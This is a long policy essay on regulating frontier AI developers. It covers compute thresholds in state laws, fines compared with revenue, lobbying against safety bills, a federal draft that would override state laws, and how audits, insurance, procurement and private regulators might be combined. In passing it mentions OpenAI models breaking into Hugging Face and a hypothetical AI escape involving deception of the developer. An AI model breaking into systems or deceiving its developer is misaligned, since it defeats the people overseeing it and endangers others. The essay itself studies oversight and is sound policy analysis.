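The most influential objection to safety rules is that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, a government that cares less about safety or freedom may end up controlling the technology. OpenAI has warned Washington of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

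Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three of its assumptions. The first is that moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation a lot, which Abiri doubts partly because of the environmental research. The third is that racing makes a country safer. Abiri argues that the same dangerous abilities soon spread to the country's enemies.

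Abiri's third point is the strongest, and it is supported by how briefly downloadable models lag behind the leading ones. The first point can support either side. If a lead lasts only months, dropping safeguards to gain a few weeks achieves little, but a delay of a few months could lose the lead altogether. On the second point, pollution rules that are cheap to follow are weak evidence about the effects of a long pause in training.

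Supporters of a slower pace would address the problem of long delays by slowing China as well. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* attributes this view to Anthropic and many China hawks. It estimates that with strict enforcement of chip controls, American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending on how many chips China learns to make itself. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that tighter controls would only make China learn faster.

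The objection therefore has some merit against a rule that delays only American developers by several months. It has little merit against requirements for tests, documentation or incident reports, which cost a frontier developer a small fraction of its revenue and need not delay a release for long. Better security for model weights would help the United States keep its lead, because a rival that steals a finished model doesn't have to spend months training its own.

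## How can competitors weaken a rule that binds them all?

A company that cannot escape a rule can still try to weaken it by building models that the rule does not cover, treating the fine as a business expense, or persuading legislators to soften the text. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are vulnerable to all three tactics. Some of Anthropic's leading models of 2026 appear to fall below the size at which these laws apply. The maximum fine in Illinois equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, and California dropped its audit requirement to satisfy opponents.

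### Which models count

The laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure a 2023 federal executive order used, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out on the forum LessWrong. A reader replied that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, may still have used more than 10^26.

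One model above the line is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But most of the duties concern its frontier models, so a company with one model above the line need not report on a strong model below it. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly shows what counts:

| Case | Treatment in Illinois |
|---|---|
| A model uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training and 3 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning | Covered, because the law adds the stages together |
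| A company trains two separate models with 6 × 10^25 operations each | Neither is covered |
| A company trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one that it keeps to itself | The larger model is covered; the text does not mention adding its operations to the smaller one's |
| A start-up with little revenue, owned by a technology giant, trains a model above the line | Full duties, because the owner's revenue counts |
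| A laboratory with no sales trains a model above the line | A basic report on each released model and incident reports, but no safety framework or audit |

The third case is the most useful to a developer that wants to avoid paperwork. Developers often train a small model on a large one's answers, a method known as distillation, because the small model is cheaper to run. The developer's safety framework would still have to cover internal use of the large model, but the small model that customers use would need no public report.

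California's law uses the same two thresholds. It also covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, so the duties can begin before training ends. DLA Piper describes the New York law as very similar in scope.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid these laws. It publishes safety reports anyway, and cheaper training is reason enough to keep them small. But the laws will cover less as training becomes more efficient. If the number of operations needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year and fall below the legal threshold while being just as dangerous. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about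 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan's disclosure makes those numbers doubtful, since he also wrote that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models used.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. In Illinois, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only if it leads to a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July hurt nobody, so a similar escape would probably be reportable only if the models had deceived their developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

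### Repairing the threshold

California's legislators foresaw that the threshold for covering a model would need to change. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's technology department to recommend changes every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Outsiders mostly cannot verify this now. But only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations. In Illinois, the first report with suggested changes is not due until January 2029.

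Measuring what a model can do would be more direct than counting operations. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But developers can aim to stay below the threshold on any measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replies that this leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer that reached the limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning.

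The simplest fix would be to apply the duties to every general-purpose model of any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development. A company can easily make one model smaller to avoid the duties, but cutting its overall research budget would make it lose to its competitors. The rule would also cover laboratories with rich investors but no sales.

### What a violation costs

The highest fine in Illinois is $3 million, for a repeat violation. That is 0.6% of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, which is barely large enough for the law to cover, and less than 0.005% for Anthropic. In the two-firm example, a firm earned an extra 20 by skipping care, and a fine of 0.6% of its sales would offset only 0.42 of that.

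| Maximum penalty | Amount for Anthropic | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Federal draft of June 2026, $1 million a day | $42 million for a six-week violation | 5½ hours |
| EU, 3% of worldwide turnover | About $2 billion | 11 days |

Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 5%. Each week of earlier release would then be worth about $65 million, and six weeks about $390 million. If the company could gain those six weeks by skipping a test promised in its framework, the Illinois fine of $3 million would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the company thought its chance of having to pay was above about 20%. The 5% figure is invented, but an increase of only about 0.2% in one week's revenue would cover the Illinois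 fine.

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a safety test that used 1% of the company's computing capacity for three days would also cost more than the fine.

The Illinois penalties look more reasonable for the duties that make up most of the law. Writing and publishing a report may cost less than $1 million, so even a modest fine gives a developer reason to do it. A developer could also lose customers if it is officially found to have broken its own safety rules. But only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and victims cannot sue under the Act. A developer that never files its disclosure statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid fee.

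The fines for breaking the Act's main duties also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so.

Fines that grow with the company solve most of this problem. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have set penalties as a percentage of computing cost, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The federal penalty of $1 million a day is a half-measure because it burdens the smallest companies it covers most. It equals about three quarters of a day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about half of one percent of a day's revenue for Anthropic.

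### Rewriting the promise

A developer in Illinois may be able to avoid a fine legally by changing its framework, since the Act obliges it to follow the framework but also lets it make changes. After a major change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A competitor's weaker safeguards would apparently be an acceptable reason.

Several developers already reserve the right to loosen their safeguards when a rival does, and the Act leaves those clauses intact. It makes any loosening public, which may embarrass the company but may also show every other developer that it can now do the same. A minimum standard written by the state would stop this, because no developer could lower it alone.

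### What California gave up

SB 1047, the bill that OpenAI said would drive engineers out of California, would have required safety plans, audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used the model in high-risk settings. That objection was serious, and Kaplan's disclosure has since strengthened the case against relying on size, so the veto is weak evidence of the companies' power.

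The history of the next bill, SB 53, is more telling. It began with less and lost more on the way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns":

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
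- They excluded models below the computing threshold.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, and had the technology department send recommendations to the legislature instead.

The last two changes explain much of the threshold problem. Legislators first narrowed the law to models above a fixed threshold, then removed the official who could have changed that threshold quickly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

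In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI models, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra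 Pledges January Action* (2026).

If California passes such a law, the companies' earlier resistance will have delayed it by two or three years, a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

### Who wanted the audit laws of 2026

The two largest independent developers supported the Illinois audit requirement. Companies and their trade associations disagreed over California's laws, which set up a system of auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

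| Organisation | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Backed the Illinois and California laws | Wants compulsory national safety requirements |
| Anthropic | Backed the Illinois law | Amodei argues that the risks now justify binding tests |
| Fathom, the nonprofit behind the verifier idea | Sponsored California's SB 813 | Promotes independent verification |
| Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation | Backed the California laws | Oversight has fallen behind the technology |
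| Encode, an advocacy group | Would support SB 813 if amended | The legislature should appoint some of the new commission's members |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed SB 813 unless amended | Seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry |
| Business Software Alliance | Opposed the California laws | A separate state system while national and international standards are still developing |

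The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded most of these positions on the July version of SB 813. The Chamber also complained that it was unclear whether the commission's standards would be advisory or effectively law. The final version gave the work to a state agency with expert working groups, which partly addresses the first complaint.

Low compliance costs explain support from OpenAI and Anthropic better than good faith or a weak law does. Both companies already publish safety frameworks, and the Illinois audit mostly checks whether a developer follows its own. The California laws require nothing of them for now. OpenAI fought SB 1047, which would have cost it more. Trade associations represent many companies that only use AI, some of which could one day need an audit but have no safety team to prepare for it.

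A rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have freed developers from liability for catastrophic harm they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a report. A company could have met that condition by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. The audit law offers no such protection and leaves duties under other laws in place.

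### One federal law instead of fifty

A national law could do more than any state law to put the same safety costs on every American developer, but it could also override stricter state rules. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported. The moratorium would have removed state rules without setting a national safety standard, and the Senate struck it from the package.

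The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, offered more in return. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, and development included everything a company does before deployment. Large developers would have been audited twice a year, and the auditors would have judged whether the developers' safeguards were adequate. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules in some cases.

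The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, argued that AI risks cross state lines. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its override of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

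Both sides have a point. The draft's audits and fines were tougher than anything the states had passed. But it would probably have blocked California's new plan to require testing during training, because such a requirement plainly regulates development. The federal audit duties would also have expired after three years. If a later Congress renewed the override of state law but let those duties lapse, developers would face neither federal nor state requirements.

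The common objection that state rules form a patchwork is currently weak for frontier developers, because the three state laws are so similar. It would be stronger if California went much further than the others. In Illinois, a state agency can designate a federal law that is at least equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits, and developers can then satisfy the state law by following the federal one. Illinois keeps its own requirements if the federal law is weaker.

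A company's position can soften between an essay and a bill, as Anthropic's did. Amodei's June proposal would have kept frontier models that failed outside tests off the market, and Anthropic's accompanying plan suggested exploring licences for evaluators. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that under this bill evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

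Anthropic competes with the companies the law would bind, and it circulated the bill's text privately, so legislators should treat its drafts as they would any other supplier's suggestions about its own inspections. A company may still have honest reasons to ask Congress for less than it thinks ideal, since a modest bill is more likely to pass.

### Do safety rules keep small rivals out?

Critics often say that large AI companies ask for regulation because only they can afford it. The reasoning is sound in principle, because a safety report costs a small company far more per sale than it costs a large one.

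Nobody knows what the Illinois audits will cost, because they do not start until 2028. A rough calculation still helps. An audit team of eight people working for three months provides two years of labour, which might cost $1 million. Five permanent employees to write frameworks and reports might add $1.5 million. These are guesses, but they can be wrong by a factor of two without changing the comparison:

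| Company's yearly revenue | $2.5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 25% |
| $500 million | 0.5% |
| $67 billion (Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026) | 0.004% |

The burden on the $500 million company is small, though it is more than 130 times as heavy as Anthropic's, as the critics would predict. A company that size would hardly turn down new customers to stay below the threshold. The cost would be ruinous for the start-up with $10 million, but the law exempts it from the framework and the audit, even if it trains a frontier model.

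California's legislators added a revenue threshold to SB 53 expressly to spare start-ups, and later raised it fivefold. If the large developers had wanted the law to crush small rivals, they would have wanted a lower threshold. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praises the computing and revenue thresholds for keeping the law's scope clear, though it thinks the definition of a frontier model needs work.

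The charge fits better among the large companies. A developer that already runs outside tests loses little when the law requires them, while a rival that skipped them has to start paying for them. The careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to support the rule. But a common requirement is supposed to make rivals bear the same costs, so this motive is not an argument against the rule.

Newcomers have more to fear from rules without a clear size limit or a public text. The federal testing framework, for example, was secret, so the selected companies that saw it gained a head start that no revenue threshold could correct. The Illinois fee could also favour the largest companies. Large developers must share the cost of running the programme "pro rata", but the Act does not specify whether their shares depend on revenue or are equal. California's November plan calls for minimum standards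 for "all AI companies". If the legislature takes that literally and requires the same tests of everyone, the start-up in the first row of the table will have to pay for them too.

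## How do the four levers compare when given the same safety requirement?

Suppose a government wants AI developers to put every powerful new model through an independent test that costs $30 million and takes six weeks before release. Of the four levers, only a market access rule is likely to make both of the large developers in this example take the test and wait for the result. The rule exempts a small developer and reaches a foreign one only through the companies that host its models. Combining the levers covers more developers, but regulators, insurers and buyers may then all rely on the same test and repeat its mistakes.

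### Four invented developers

- The government supplier earns $40 billion a year, including $2 billion from public agencies.
- The consumer company also earns $40 billion, almost all of it from private subscribers.
- The foreign developer publishes its models for anyone to download and earns nothing from them in this country. Local hosting companies rent out access to them.
- The small developer earns $490 million, just under the $500 million at which the law's main duties begin.

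If a new model raises sales by 5%, a six-week delay costs each large company about $230 million, nearly eight times the testing fee. The same delay costs the small developer about $3 million, but the fee is 6% of its yearly revenue. Large companies will therefore object mostly to the delay, and small ones to the fee.

The price of an audit is deliberately high. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels costs $300,000 to $600,000. They put Level 2 at $1 million or more, and the top two levels at several million dollars a year. Computing can add a lot to the bill. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI processing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, on credits that OpenAI paid for.

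A cheaper test would barely help the large companies, because the delay would stay the same. If the test cost $1 million, the total cost to each would fall only from $260 million to $231 million. The six-week delay is fairly short for a thorough audit, since Brundage and colleagues expect Level 2 audits to take months.

The table shows each lever alone. In it, no law requires insurance, the sales rule covers a market that provides half of each large company's revenue, and the audit law has the same fines as the one in Illinois.

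| | Contract clause | Insurance terms | Sales rule | Audit law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the government supplier? | Yes, for models it sells to agencies | Only if it wants cover | Yes | Yes |
| The consumer company? | No | Only if it wants cover | Yes | Yes |
| The foreign developer? | Only if a contractor offers its model to an agency | No | Only through hosts | On paper, but fines are hard to collect |
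| The small developer? | Only if it sells to agencies | Only if it wants cover | No, exempt | No, exempt |
| Who pays for the test? | The supplier, perhaps through higher prices | The developer | The developer or the host | The developer |
| Who checks? | The agency | The insurer | A regulator | An auditor the developer chooses |
| What does refusal cost? | Government sales | Insurance cover | All sales in that market | A fine of $1 million to $3 million |
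| What is the cheapest escape? | Delay only the government's version | Go uninsured | Stay below the threshold, or use the model only internally | Hire a lenient auditor |

### Results that may surprise

Insurance terms alone would probably not get any of the four developers to take the test, so insurers would have to settle for cheaper checks. Suppose a large company can buy $2 billion of cover for $200 million a year. Delaying one model would cost more than the whole premium, so the company would rather go without cover than delay. The small developer might pay $5 million a year for a $50 million policy, and neither it nor its insurer would spend $30 million on a test for a policy that small.

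Under the contract clause, the government supplier takes the test but doesn't delay its general release. The company can sell the model to private customers on schedule and to agencies six weeks later. This costs about $42 million per model, far less than the $2 billion of sales it keeps. The test might reveal a flaw that the company could fix for everyone, but private customers would already have been using the flawed model by then.

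Agencies could instead require a test before any release. With three new models a year, that would cost the supplier about $780 million, so it would give up its government sales unless it made more than 39 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales. The consumer company would not have to wait for a test and could win some of the supplier's private customers.

Under the sales rule, both large companies take the test, because refusing would cost each of them $20 billion a year. The delay also costs them less than $230 million, since they can release the model abroad first and neither loses customers at home to the other's new model, which has to wait too.

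The audit law covers the same large companies as the sales rule, but a company that skips the test saves about $260 million and owes at most $3 million. It may not even need to break the law openly, because it could hire an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and might finish in a week. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, describes in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) how such an evaluator could then issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for a broader endorsement.

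It is unclear who would pay to test the foreign developer's free model. If one host paid, its competitors could offer the tested model without sharing the cost. A regulator could instead charge every host a share, which would be about $1.9 million if there were 16 hosts, the number Bresnick counted for DeepSeek's latest model. But the rule would not delay anyone who ran the model on their own chips.

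The exemption gives the small developer a strong reason to stay small. Another $10 million in sales would bring the company to the threshold, and it would then have to pay $30 million for each new model. A cheap yearly audit would hardly have this effect. The government could phase in the fee as companies grow, or pay part of it. Exempting the company altogether is risky, because revenue doesn't reliably indicate what a model can do.

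### Why the levers need one another

Insurers and buyers mostly cannot do this kind of testing themselves. CSIS argues that insurers' most basic problem is that they cannot see which models their clients run, how clients manage them or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It expects the market's other problems to become easier to solve once insurers have this information. An outside test could provide some of it.

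Sharing one test also saves money and time. Separate tests for a regulator, an insurer and a government buyer would cost the developer $90 million and could take 18 weeks if run one after another. Brundage and colleagues say that a shared audit helps buyers who lack the staff to judge a model. They also point out that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model.

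Audits need someone with the power to act on them, such as the pollution regulator in Gujarat. The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. Desai notes that it calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to make them or what counts as independent. The company's own staff deal with the findings, overseen by a board committee. A regulator that can block a sale, or a customer that can refuse to buy, has less reason than the company does to overlook a bad result.

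A duty to insure needs a rule that bars uninsured companies from selling, like the entry condition for tankers in American oil-spill law. In the example, the large companies would buy insurance if they would otherwise lose $20 billion of sales. Their insurers could then require the test, as long as no other insurer offered weaker terms.

The levers can also fill one another's gaps. Government contracts don't need a revenue threshold, so an agency could require a cheaper test from the small developer. Insurers could refuse to cover hosts that offer untested downloadable models.

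### Proposals to combine them

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose combining insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence, the checks investors make before investing. Developers would disclose information in a standard form, and audit findings would help public buyers and investors decide. This could put pressure on the consumer company, which has no government contracts but may need investors. However, investors lose money when a model is late, so they may care more about a clean report than a strict test. Tomei and colleagues recognise that compliance costs can burden small firms and keep newcomers out.

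Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an audit before buying AI, especially for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. The contract could specify the assurance level, the risks the audit must cover and the accreditation the auditor needs. They also want government contracts to require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. In the example, these requirements would apply to the government supplier but not the consumer company.

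Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some frontier developers do not sell to governments, and that a few put little emphasis on releasing products at all. Insurers, investors and business customers may not make up the difference. They therefore treat procurement as a starting point and discuss a legal requirement for audits above some threshold, though they do not recommend a particular version. Their proposals are mainly for closed models and so help less with the foreign developer.

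Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs a nonprofit that promotes audits and is partly funded by the insurer AIUC. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports his view that large business customers could also demand audits of the models they buy.

Companies can already buy a service that combines auditing and insurance standards. According to Desai, AIUC and the American accountants' association AICPA recently announced the service, which pairs an examination of a company's security controls with AIUC-1 certification. It is better suited to businesses that use AI agents than to developers about to release a frontier model.

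### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious proposal is in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic. Governments would decide what result they want and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators could set requirements, run tests and impose fines. Governments would check their results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

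Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer, including developers of open models, must have a contract with a licensed testing company. To get a licence, a testing company would have to convince a group of experts that its methods justify "high confidence" that a model will not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would review the licensed companies regularly and raise the standard as attacks improved.

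Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which AI companies opt in to earn public trust and more legal certainty. The consumer company could stay out of such a scheme, so Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version is much closer to a common requirement.

Private regulators could also hold licences in several countries. A developer that needed separate $30 million tests in three countries might then need only one, if all three accepted the same tester. Governments could still set their own standards, so they would not have to agree on a treaty first.

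In theory, the private regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because each must achieve the government's result to keep its licence. This depends on whether the government can measure that result. It can count crashes among self-driving cars, but it cannot wait for a biological attack to find out which testers were careless. Officials would have to test some approved models themselves by attacking them, so they would still need much of the expertise that the plan is meant to get from the market.

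Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the market may be too small if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. At $30 million a test, five developers each releasing three models a year would spend $450 million, which might be enough revenue. But if three testing companies shared five clients, each would have only one or two, and losing one could ruin it. A government could reduce the pressure to keep clients by assigning testers to developers, but developers would then lose the freedom to choose their testers, which is what makes it a market.

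They also warn that private regulators could side with their clients, that governments might not pay for proper oversight, and that freely available models would remain hard to control. They cite two earlier failures. Credit rating agencies misjudged risks before the 2008 financial crisis, when the law shielded them from liability for errors and no government body formally supervised them. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator lacked the money to oversee the company properly.

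### One mistake repeated everywhere

Combining the levers makes the test more powerful and its mistakes more harmful. If regulators, insurers and buyers all accept the same report, a dangerous model that wrongly passes can be sold, insured and offered for government contracts. The tanker *Erika* passed several checks in a similar way, partly because inspectors and insurers relied on its classification certificate. Tomei and colleagues note a related danger in AI, where a fault in a component that many products share can spread to all of them.

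Such mistakes are likely while testing methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

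Failing a company by mistake would also do more harm than it does now. The consumer company could lose its insurance and half its sales because of one tester's error. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before an audit report is final and take unresolved disputes to arbitration.

They also want a large and varied pool of auditors, to reduce the risk of a single point of failure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. This could stop developers from choosing friendly evaluators, but if the body accredited only one testing method, every evaluator would share that method's weaknesses.

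Having more auditors helps only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose one test misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If a second test is fully independent, the chance that both miss the flaw is 1%. If half of the misses come from a weakness in a method that both testers use, the chance is about 5%. A regulator should therefore ask the second tester to use a different method rather than just hire another firm to repeat the first test.

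A second test is fairly cheap for a large developer. If both tests run during the same six weeks, the second raises the total cost from $260 million to $290 million and adds no delay. The small developer would spend another 6% of its yearly revenue, so it makes sense to start by requiring two tests from the largest companies.
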